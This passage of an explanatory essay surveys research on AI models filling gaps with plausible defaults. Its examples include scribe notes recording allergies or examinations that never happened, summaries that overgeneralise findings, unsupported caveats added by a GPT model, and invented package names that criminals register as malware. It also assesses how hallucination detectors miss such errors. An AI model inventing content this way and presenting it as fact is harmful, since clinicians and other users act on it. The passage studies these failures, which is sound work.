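Other additions also match what such notes usually contain. In one consultation, a doctor asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the patient had received this advice during the visit. Several notes gave a sex for patients whose sex nobody had mentioned. In a more dangerous case, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could lead another doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. This error is harder to classify because the usual entry for allergies is "none".

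The 31.3 per cent therefore covers more than reconstruction. Only 29 per cent of the findings were additions, and most of the rest left out or misstated something in the consultation. The scribes also had no patient records, which in a real clinic might have supplied names, sexes and dates. Without the errors about identity and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8 per cent.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) measured additions more directly in a pilot at a Californian health system, reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. Doctors checked 356 AI-drafted notes of their own consultations in 2024. In 11.5 per cent of the notes they found invented content, such as advice on substance abuse or a history of osteoporosis that nobody had discussed, and they rated it a serious risk in nine notes. The true rate of invention could be higher,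 because the doctors were working from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. A doctor who nearly always checks the throat may well remember checking it when they hadn't, for the same reason that Brewer and Treyens's participants remembered books.

The rate is much lower when errors are counted by sentence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47 per cent of 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes, and judged 44 per cent of those serious enough to affect care. If such errors were independent, a 20-sentence note would have about a one in four chance of containing at least one, so the sentence rate is closer to the note rates than it looks.

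Staff in an outpatient trial described something very close to plausible reconstruction. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47 per cent of surveyed staff reported hallucinations, including drug allergies, smoking status and blood pressure that nobody had discussed. The evaluation also describes a tendency towards "particular diagnoses and their typical features". These impressions don't give an error rate, but they suggest that clinicians notice the pattern even though they don't have a name for it.

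None of these studies shows that AI scribes are worse than doctors, who also write notes from habit and templates. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that reported hallucinations in 31 per cent of AI notes and 20 per cent of doctors' notes on the same visits.

If models add content mainly where information is missing, they should add less when they have everything they need. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) is consistent with this. It covers 135 letters asking insurers to approve treatment, written from prompts that supplied all the clinical data, and reports no invented drugs, clinical values or trials. It warns that incomplete records might produce a different result. The study had no comparison letters written from incomplete records, so it can't show that the complete data was the reason.

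### Where inference ends

Some apparent additions to medical notes are normal clinical practice. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* that evaluators often mistake clinical reasoning for hallucination. They work for Augnito, a vendor, and studied SOAP notes, which record the patient's account (subjective), the findings (objective), the assessment and the plan. A doctor who hears "pain after I eat" may write "postprandial pain". If the patient also has burning pain and takes ibuprofen every day, the doctor may write "peptic ulcer disease" without having said it aloud.

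In one study, researchers had a language model write notes for 100 consultations and used another as a judge. When they told the judge to flag every claim that the transcript did not state explicitly, the average hallucination rate was 35.2 per cent. They then told it to accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names and reasonable clinical inferences, and gave it medical reference material. The rate fell to 9.1 per cent, close to the human annotators' 10.4 per cent.

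They are right that a judge shouldn't count "lisinopril" as an error when the patient said "Zestril", a brand name for the same drug. But two similar averages don't show that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims, and the sample note in their appendix shows that the second standard can allow claims the transcript doesn't support. The note describes the patient as "Alert, in no acute distress". The judge accepted this as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs. The note also gives his age as 54, which nobody mentions. It records a 15 pack-year history of smoking, where a pack-year is a pack a day for a year. The patient had said only that he smoked for about fifteen years, so the figure assumes a pack a day.

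One way to tell an inference from an unsupported entry is to ask whether the line would change if the consultation had been different. Without the burning pain and the ibuprofen, there would be little reason to diagnose an ulcer. But a patient doubled over in pain could have said the same words, and the transcript would give the model no reason to drop "in no acute distress".

It also matters whether the line is a conclusion or an observation. In the note about the cough, "Probable viral infection" is a conclusion that depends on the conversation, and the next doctor can check it against the symptoms in the same note. "Throat normal" reports an examination that never happened, so the doctor can't check it that way and may use it to rule something out.

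Even a sound diagnosis can misrepresent what the doctor thought. One doctor in the outpatient trial complained that the scribe "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". A doctor who suspects something else but hasn't said so needs the scribe to leave the assessment open.

The errors that Fox and colleagues found also can't be dismissed as clinical inference. They told their reviewing models to reject any candidate error that was at all defensible, and the models' grounds for rejection included reasonable inference and documentation convention. Nearly a third of notes still had an error after these rejections.

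Their results do support the wider point that the error rate depends on the standard applied. When one of the models re-reviewed 1,295 candidate errors from a sample of notes, it confirmed 9.3 per cent under the strict instruction and 79.0 per cent when told to apply the standard of an informal reviewer. The share of notes with an error rose from 28 to 97 per cent. Two clinicians agreed with 32 of 33 errors that the strict review had confirmed, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be real errors. Either the strict standard misses many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone flags.

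Researchers had already found this problem in summaries of everyday conversation. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) describes a dialogue in which Greg asks Betsy to pick up Johnny from kindergarten because he has to work late. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which is probably right, but neither of them says so. The researchers called this *circumstantial inference*, meaning a plausible conclusion that the conversation suggests but does not directly support. It made up about 38 per cent of the errors by the two large models they tested, GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, but only 1 per cent of those by BART, an older and smaller model. About 23 per cent of GPT-4's summaries contained an error of any kind.

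They thought such inferences could be reasonable in casual conversation, because people leave out knowledge they share. They were more worried about medicine, where a model might infer from a discussion of blood sugar that a patient has diabetes.

It is hard to tell whether newer models do this less. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026) tells its automated judge to mark reasonable inferences as "no error", so "their son" might now pass. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) notes that papers categorize errors in dialogue summaries differently, which makes their results hard to compare. A lower error rate could mean that models make fewer circumstantial inferences or that researchers have stopped counting them.

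### Audiences and topics that the documents don't mention

Journalists have less room for inference than doctors, because they need a source for each claim. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, nearly all of them news articles and legal documents. They asked five questions, ranging from very broad to very specific, and supplied 10, 100 or 300 documents, except that ChatGPT accepted at most 100.

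Of the 40 answers, 12 (30 per cent) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40 per cent for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 per cent for NotebookLM. Hagar and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's lower rate to its citations, which is plausible, but the sample is small. If all three tools were equally reliable, NotebookLM would still do this much better by chance about 7 per cent of the time. One person judged all the answers, and the models date from mid-2025.

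The kinds of error are more informative than the error rates. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often, they described an article as written for a general audience, or a court filing as intended for lawyers, when the document contained no such statement. These descriptions would probably be true of almost any news article or court filing, and many readers would consider them harmless, but they are reconstructions based on the type of document.

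The tools also presented opinions as facts, for example by repeating a senator's view of TikTok's dangers without attributing it. The cause may simply be length rather than genre, since a summary has to be shorter than its source and "the senator argued that" is easy to cut. Other errors were worse. For example, ChatGPT described the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the document it cited never claimed.

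Models can also make up content when asked to summarise something the documents don't discuss. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, gave models sets of news articles or conversations and asked for a summary of what they contained on a particular subtopic. In 250 cases, the subtopic suited the general theme but none of the documents discussed it. The prompt told the models to answer "No insights found" if there was nothing relevant. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway about 79 per cent of the time and GPT-4o up to 44 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B did best, declining in about 71 per cent of cases. The models wrote these summaries more often when given more documents, perhaps because a larger set offers more material that seems close to the topic.

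Even on topics that the documents did cover, many of the models' errors only paraphrased the topic in general terms. Someone who knew the topic but hadn't read the documents could have written them. The models are now old, so the rates are little evidence of how current ones perform. The more recent test with the E.L.I.A. specification's table of contents had a similar result.

### Does genre explain exaggerated science?

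Summaries of scientific papers often make broader claims than the papers do. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries turned claims about a particular group into claims about a whole category, changed the past tense to the present, or turned descriptions into recommendations. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" and left out the dose and the 26 weeks.

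Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. Llama's summaries contained one in 89 cases, and in 93 when the prompt told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. Across the models, that instruction roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Similarly, the instruction to rely on visual evidence made models more likely to describe missing images.

The measure is strict enough to count changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" as an overgeneralisation, though many scientists write that way. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't assess whether the broader claims were justified. But someone who asks for a summary of a paper wants the paper's own claims, and the dulaglutide example leaves out information a doctor would need.

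Genre may explain why the models generalise, since popular accounts of science tend to use the present tense and leave out the sample, but two results count against this. Experts who summarised the same medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch* did not generalise significantly more than the articles did, while the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Those experts write for other doctors, though, so the models may have been following the conventions of a more popular genre. The three Claude models' summaries also did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they generalised, so the task alone doesn't make a model generalise.

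Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may be responsible, because the people who rate answers may prefer confident and widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises another possibility, that models interpret *generics* (unquantified statements such as "parental warmth is protective") more broadly than scientists intend. That can't be the whole explanation, because the most common change in the 2025 study was from a quantified claim to a generic one, where the original contained no generic to misread.

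A better test of genre keeps the source the same and changes only the kind of text requested. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase scientific findings and also rewrite them as if for *The New York Times*. The models also paraphrased sentences from radiology reports and simplified them for patients. Another model judged whether each version expressed more or less certainty than the original. The table shows how often the certainty changed in either direction.

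| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

All five models changed the certainty of scientific findings more often when writing news. Claude and Gemini adopted phrases typical of science journalism, such as "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the paper's own "We find" and changed less. This is good evidence that genre contributes, but it isn't the only cause, because a plain paraphrase changed the certainty of at least 37.5 per cent of the findings. Four of the five models changed the certainty less often when writing for patients than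 when paraphrasing, so not every popular genre has this effect. In the rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase certainty as to reduce it.

The newest GPT models can err in the other direction, by adding unsupported caveats. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs, taken from computer science papers written before ChatGPT, so that they would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs that analysed results, GPT-6 Astra's revisions averaged 1.30 unsupported caveats per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. It also retracted at least one of the original claims in about 40 per cent of those paragraphs. Claude Opus 5.5 added almost no caveats under the same prompt.

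Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers. They found that most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added caveats were redundant. The model added no caveats when asked only to polish the text. When asked to make a paragraph scientifically accurate, with no mention of review, it added about 80 per cent as many caveats as when asked to prepare the paragraph for reviewers.

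The additions therefore depend on what the user asks for, as we would expect if the model were adding what the genre usually contains. But the original papers had passed peer review with almost no such caveats, so a model that reproduced the usual content of published papers would have left them out. The added caveats look more like attempts to answer objections a reviewer might raise.

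## Why reconstructed content is hard to detect

The employee who got the answer "30 days" could check it by opening the travel policy, but doing that for every answer would remove most of the reason to use the model. Developers therefore use checks that don't require a person to read the document. Many of these checks are designed to detect signs of invention, such as an answer that changes when someone repeats the question. A default answer shows few of those signs because it is stable and sounds right.

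### Asking the same question again

*Semantic entropy* is a well-known check based on repetition. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked a model each question ten times with some randomness, sorted the answers into groups that mean the same thing, and measured how widely the answers were spread over the groups:

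SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. If a company keeps its model's probabilities private, the share of sampled answers in each group serves as an estimate. A second language model puts two answers in the same group if it judges that each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. The entropy is zero when all ten answers mean the same thing.

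The method targets *confabulations*, which Farquhar and colleagues define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary. When they repeatedly asked a model what the drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. They explicitly exclude errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions it learned from its training data.

Suppose the model that has no scan of the travel policy gives a deadline of 30 days a probability of 60 per cent, 14 days 25 per cent, 17 days 1 per cent and seven other deadlines 2 per cent each. How much its answers vary depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls randomness. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares each probability before rescaling. The square of 0.60 is 0.36, the square of 0.25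 is 0.0625, and the other squares total about 0.003, so about 85 per cent of answers will be "30 days" and nearly all the others "14 days".

| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Nine "30 days", one "14 days" | −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.33 |
| Ten different form numbers | ln 10 | 2.30 |
| Ten "17 days", read from a clear scan | −(1 ln 1) | 0 |

Entropy here is measured in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm. A threshold of 1 nat catches the invented form number but lets through both the wrong "30 days" and the correct "17 days". A threshold of 0.2 would catch this set of guesses, but about one time in five all ten answers would be "30 days" and the entropy would be zero.

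Repeating the question works worst where the genre is most uniform, and better where the default answer is weaker. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities as they are, ten runs might produce six answers of "30 days", two of "14 days" and one each of two other deadlines. The entropy is then 1.09, just above the threshold. (Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 but discarded the least likely tokens, which would remove some of that variety.) If 90 per cent of companies allowed 30 days, the typical result would again be nine answers of "30 days", even at this temperature. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses of missing medical images varied a good deal over 200 runs, so repetition would have raised suspicion.

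The usual score for a detector like this is the *AUROC*, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version based on wording rather than meaning. This is a solid result, but the models had no documents to read. Some of the question sets came with passages that contained the answers, and Farquhar and colleagues withheld them because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study.

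They also extended the method to longer texts by turning each claim into a question and asking the model to answer it several times. For the note about the cough, the line "Throat normal" might become "How did the throat look?" A model would probably answer "normal" every time, because the question implies that somebody looked.

### Names that keep coming back

A model can repeat the same invention when given the same prompt again, as invented software names show. Programmers install packages of ready-made code by typing their names, and models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43 per cent of the prompts and never came back for 39 per cent.

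Package names are only an analogy for document content, but they show that a model can repeat an invention consistently. Nearly half of these invented names would have passed a check that trusts whatever a model repeats.

Some of the repeated names may be particular to one model, however, rather than defaults that anyone could guess. Across the 16 models in the wider study, 81 per cent of the distinct invented names came from only one model. Low randomness can also lead a model to repeat an arbitrary choice, which makes the choice look settled. These models date from 2023 and 2024. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the main experiment on five newer models and found invented names in 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of package mentions, but ran each prompt only once, so there is no newer figure for how often names repeat.

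Criminals can exploit this stability by publishing a malicious package under a name that a model keeps recommending. Checking that the package exists then fails as a defence, because the malicious package does exist. Of the 2,282 distinct names that the five models invented, someone had registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

### Asking a different model

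A second model might catch what repetition misses, provided that it makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how much depends on that condition. If the two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both are wrong at once is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose again that 80 companies in 100 have a 30-day deadline, and that each of two models gets 20 policies wrong. If their errors are independent (ρ = 0), they are both wrong about 4 policies. If both ignore every policy and answer "30 days", then ρ = 1 and they are both wrong about all 20, with the same answer each time. Comparing them reveals nothing at all.

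Real models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs.

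Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But defaults would produce agreement in the same way, since a tempting option is one that many models expect. A less interesting explanation for the pattern among accurate models is that some official answers are wrong, so models that agree on the right answer would be counted as sharing an error.

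The agreement is even higher in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but some of those correct answers must be luck, because 15 models attempted each multiple-choice question.

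Choosing models from different companies is the standard remedy, but it helps less than people hope. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether fixed claims were true. With one method of reading the judgements from the models' internal numbers, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The models' individual accuracy made more difference than whether they came from the same family. Gorbett and colleagues also cite an estimate by Kohli (2026) that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

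None of these tests gave the models a document to read, so they don't measure how often two models reconstruct the same clause. The closest evidence is the test with the E.L.I.A. specification, in which models from three companies filled the gaps with the same programming conventions.

When five models invent the same package name, something they have in common must have led them to it, because they would almost never hit on the same arbitrary string by chance. Only 104 of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's data came from all five models, and 54 of those were one character away from the name of a real package. Churilov suggests that the models learned such names from tutorials that refer to packages informally, or stretched a real naming convention too far.

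Agreement therefore counts for more when the answer is hard to guess, such as a 17-day deadline, than when it is the default.

### Checking for contradictions

Contradictions can also reveal a model's errors. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and asked about each separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so the error can be detected without knowing the right answer. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error.

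Checking for contradictions can't detect what Gorbett and colleagues call a *flip*, in which a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that contradictions exposed 30 to 78 per cent of the errors that pairs of models shared in their text answers, and that the rest were flips.

A model that firmly assumes a detail will answer questions about it consistently, even if the detail is wrong. For example, a model that wrongly assumes a 30-day deadline will accept "employees have more than 20 days to claim" and reject "employees have 20 days or less". It will also calculate that an employee whose trip ends on 1 March has until 31 March to claim. More questions of this kind only make the wrong deadline look better supported.

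### Checkers with and without the document

Developers often have one model grade another's answer. What the grader can achieve depends mainly on whether it has the document.

A grader without the policy can judge only whether the answer is plausible. Using the same prior as before, it would rate "30 days" as 60 times as likely as "17 days", so it would favor the wrong answer when the policy is unusual. Kim and colleagues observed a milder form of this problem when they used models' own answers to grade other models. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

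Checking for plausibility works better on arbitrary fabrication than on reconstructed content. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether package names were real, including names the models had invented. Three of the four were right more than 75 per cent of the time. When asked directly, a model may be able to identify a name it invented as unfamiliar, but a reconstructed detail such as "30 days" is too common to stand out in this way.

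A grader can check an answer much better if it has the document to compare it with. But it still has to read the document, and may fail in the same way as the model it is grading. A vision-language model that misreads "sdanartd" as "standard" when transcribing a page could well do so again when checking the transcription.

Additions are harder for such a grader to catch than substitutions. It can reject "30 days" by finding the one line that says 17, but to reject "Throat normal" it has to establish that nothing in the whole consultation supports the line, and then decide that the line isn't a reasonable inference. The audit of AI scribes showed how much the measured error rate can depend on that decision.

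### Do people notice?

There is little direct evidence that people miss errors that fit their expectations, though it seems obvious that they would. The doctors who checked AI-drafted notes in the Californian pilot were working from memory, and nobody had planted errors in the notes, so we can't tell from the study how many they missed. The researchers who transcribed the Uruguayan archive did not test whether readers catch garbled names more often than wrong but plausible ones.

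Ahmed and colleagues' annotators disagreed far more often about replies to a wrong image of the right type than about replies to a blank one. This is a hint that people may also find it harder to judge an answer when the evidence looks roughly as it should, although the finding concerns disagreement between annotators, not errors they missed.

A proper experiment would plant both kinds of error in the same summaries and count how many of each readers caught. The two counts might be closer than the theory suggests. "Submit Form TR-4471" also sounds fine to someone who hasn't seen the policy, because forms do have numbers like that. The difference may appear only when people act on the answer. An employee who searches for Form TR-4471 will find within minutes that it doesn't exist, while one who plans to claim on day 25 will discover the mistake eight days after the deadline.

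### Looking at attention

The checks described so far use only the model's answers. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also examine its attention to the input. If the model attends little to the policy as it writes "30", it is probably relying on its prior.

*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) compared this idea with semantic entropy on six open models. Semantic entropy was the best detector of errors about general knowledge but did poorly on errors about a supplied passage. These included passages that contradicted well-known facts, which resemble a policy with an unusual deadline. On passages that contradicted themselves, one Qwen model's semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Hajji and colleagues conclude that such passages lead a model to give consistent answers, so a repetition check finds no disagreement between them.

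The best of their attention methods scored 0.72 on the same test. It gives each token in the answer a confidence score:

c(t) = αp(t) + (1 − α) a(t) c(t − 1)

Here p(t) is the probability the model gave to token t, a(t) is its average attention to the input tokens, c(t − 1) is the previous token's confidence score, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Low scores across an answer mark it as suspicious.

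The improvement over semantic entropy is large, but it may have little to do with attention to the passage. A token's attention to everything before it adds up to 1, so the average over a 500-token passage can't exceed 0.002. At that size the second term barely affects the score. An earlier version of the method, which uses only each token's attention to the one just before it, scored 0.71. Hajji and colleagues also chose α to maximize results on the benchmarks they reported, which would inflate the scores of all the attention methods.

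A more basic problem with using attention to detect overriding is that a model can attend to a word and still write something else. In the FaithC4 experiments, Qwen3-VL-4B gave more attention to words with scrambled letters than to the same words spelled normally, but it still restored some of them to their normal spelling.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison of 46 measures of uncertainty in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* They used three small, old models because people had already gone through a set of these models' answers and marked every statement that the supplied documents didn't support. Most of the measures worked reasonably well on short factual questions, but most families of measures were close to chance on the marked answers about documents.

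For the largest of the three models, Llama 2 13B, answer length was the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.75, followed by an attention score at 0.69. Longer answers have more chances to go wrong. Of the shortest fifth of answers, 27 per cent contained an unsupported statement, compared with 85 per cent of the longest fifth. The attention score also tends to rise with length, which may explain part of its success. Among answers of similar length, its AUROC ranged from no better than chance (0.50) for the shortest to fairly good (0.77) for the longest.

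Agnimo and colleagues call the attention score a promising candidate for detecting errors about supplied documents. That seems fair as a suggestion for further testing. A measure's ranking on one kind of task barely predicted its ranking on another, so a developer would have to test the score on the documents in question.

### Training a probe to spot errors

A probe, the kind of simple classifier that separated "mirage" answers from others in the radiology test, can also learn to recognise misread text. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) trained probes on two open vision-language models that answered questions about text in photographs, charts and video. They argue that semantic entropy is poorly suited to this task because a single character can matter, as when a model reads a speed limit of 50 as 60.

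Each method's score was how often it correctly chose whether to answer or decline. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best probes were right 75 per cent of the time. Using the probability of the model's own tokens gave 67 per cent, and comparing five repeated answers character by character gave 65 per cent. Telling the model to answer "I don't know" when uncertain gave 43 per cent, because it almost never did so. For Gemma 3 12B, the same type of probe scored 73 per cent, only slightly better than the 71 per cent from comparing repeated answers.

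The signal was usually strongest in the middle layers and faded towards the end, so a model may contain information about its own unreliability that never reaches the answer. People with access to those layers might be able to use that information, but customers of commercial models usually don't have access.

Probes trained on one kind of material often failed on another. The Qwen probes trained on charts, maps and web pages were right only 54 per cent of the time on the other three collections, compared with 68 per cent for repetition. Probes trained on the most varied collection did better, at 67 per cent compared with 63 per cent for repetition. The training labels also recorded only whether an answer was right. A probe trained mostly on blurred characters has had little chance to learn to recognise when a model reads a clear word and replaces it.

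Two models' errors can stay correlated even when their judgments are read from their internal activations. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced the models' text answers with probes of those activations, the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent. The whole improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, and their errors were as correlated as those of the text answers. The researchers then trained a detector to find the false claims among those both models had accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets and about 0.65 on new ones.

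| Detector | What it had to find | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Wrong answers from general knowledge | Farquhar and colleagues | AUROC 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | Wrong answers about self-contradictory passages | Hajji and colleagues | AUROC 0.47 |
| Attention and token probability | Wrong answers about self-contradictory passages | Hajji and colleagues | AUROC 0.72 |
| Attention score | Statements that supplied documents don't support | Agnimo and colleagues | AUROC 0.69 (one model) |
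| Answer length | Statements that supplied documents don't support | Agnimo and colleagues | AUROC 0.75 (one model) |
| Probes on hidden layers | Misread text in images | Yao and colleagues | 75% right decisions (one model) |
| Probes on two models | False claims that both models accept | Gorbett and colleagues | AUROC 0.82, or about 0.65 on new data |

The studies used different models and tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. The contrast between the first two rows is more reliable because Hajji and colleagues found the same pattern within a single study. These researchers examined the internals only of open models, most of which were small.

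### Taking the document away

Evidence removal tests for the default directly. A program sends the model the question twice, once with the policy and once without it. If the answer is "17 days" with the policy and "30 days" without it, the policy changed the answer. Image gain, used earlier on Greek and Arabic pages, makes the same comparison token by token.

The drawback is false alarms. Even if a model reads all 100 policies perfectly, the check flags its 80 correct answers of "30 days", because the model would have given the same answers without the policies. A flag means only that the answer could have been a guess. Flags are still useful for deciding which answers to look up, at least in genres where defaults are less common than in travel policies.

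The check can also miss errors. On the faint scan, the answer changes from 30 days to 14, which shows that the model used the scan, but the right answer is 17.

Asking a model whether a missing document would have changed its answer may not reveal the problem. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) found that ten vision-language models tended to underestimate the effect of missing inputs. In one task, a model named a film's genres from either the plot summary or the poster, and predicted what it would answer if it had both. The researchers then supplied both. In the median case, the answer changed for 70.1 per cent of films. The median predicted rate of change was no more than 9.6 per cent on any of the four tasks. The models underestimated the change in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input.

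Some of that gap comes from the method. A list of genres counts as changed if a single genre differs, and the predictions and the final answers came from differently worded prompts. The main prompt also included a hint that repeating the current answer was normal. When Javadov and colleagues removed that hint for two of the models, the median predicted rate for films rose from 10 to 32 per cent. But the models still usually predicted too little change, and their self-reports depend so much on wording that they are a poor substitute for running the comparison.

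### Making the model quote

An easier check is to require the model to quote the sentence its answer comes from, and have an ordinary program search the document for those exact words. If the model answers a question about a travel policy by quoting "Employees must submit claims within 30 days" and the policy contains no such sentence, the search won't find it, however reasonable it sounds. If the policy never arrived, the search won't find any of the model's quotations.

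A citation can point to a real document that doesn't contain the claim. Still, NotebookLM, which cites its sources, made fewer errors than the other tools in the test with the TikTok documents. A model can also write "the passage states" before something the passage doesn't state, as some did in Madiraju's experiment.

A genuine quotation may not support the answer. If the policy requires employees to book flights 30 days ahead, the model can quote that rule to support a 30-day refund deadline, and a search for the quotation will succeed. Someone still has to check that the quotation supports the answer, but they only have to read one sentence instead of the whole policy. Requiring quotations also works better for some kinds of text than others. It would remove "Throat normal" from the note about the cough, but it could also remove "Probable viral infection", which the doctor implied but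 didn't say.

Quotations from scanned documents are harder to check, because a program can search only a transcription. If the scan says "17 days" and the same vision-language model produced both the transcription and the quotation, both may say "30 days". A transcription from an older OCR program is less likely to contain that error, but it will have more small errors, so the search has to tolerate a few wrong characters. A search that tolerates two will accept "30 days" as a match for "17 days", so it should require at least the numbers to match exactly.

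## Where the error falls in taxonomies of hallucination, and whether it is a distinct kind

When an employee asks about the travel policy several times, the invented form number changes and the wrong "30 days" does not. Whether that makes them different kinds of error depends on how one sorts errors, and researchers have proposed several schemes. Four cases are enough to compare them:

- Deadline: the policy gives 17 days and the model answers 30.
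- Form number: the policy contains no form number and the model names Form TR-4471.
- Word: the page has "sdanartd" in clear print and the model transcribes it as "standard".
- Receipts: the policy never mentions receipts, but the model's summary tells employees to keep them. This happens to be true, because the company's finance handbook requires it.

In every case except the form number, the model supplied what such a text usually contains. A scheme that captured plausible reconstruction would group the deadline, the word and the receipts, and leave the form number out.

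### Comparing the answer with a source

The best-known scheme divides hallucinations into *intrinsic* and *extrinsic*. Maynez and colleagues introduced it for summaries in 2020, and Ji and colleagues adopted it in a 2023 survey. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) restates the survey as saying that intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source material and extrinsic ones are fabrications that the source can't verify. The form number and the receipts are both extrinsic, so the scheme puts an arbitrary string in the same class as sensible advice that happens to be true.

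Huang and colleagues wanted a scheme that also worked when a model has no source text. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes their scheme as separating *factuality* hallucinations, which contradict or invent facts about the world, from *faithfulness* hallucinations, which depart from the instructions, the supplied context or the answer's own logic. An error can be both. "30 days" departs from the policy and is also false about the company, whereas the advice about receipts only departs from the policy. If the company dropped its rule on receipts, that advice would become a factuality error too, even though the model had done the same thing.

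Bang and colleagues object to mixing hallucination with factuality. They redefine an "intrinsic" hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the input, and an "extrinsic" one as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes. If a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date, but Bang and colleagues don't call it a hallucination because it agrees with the training data.

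Their example of an intrinsic hallucination is in effect an against-default edit. A document states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. The user asks where the document says they took place, and the model answers Paris. This answer matches the real world but still counts as a hallucination.

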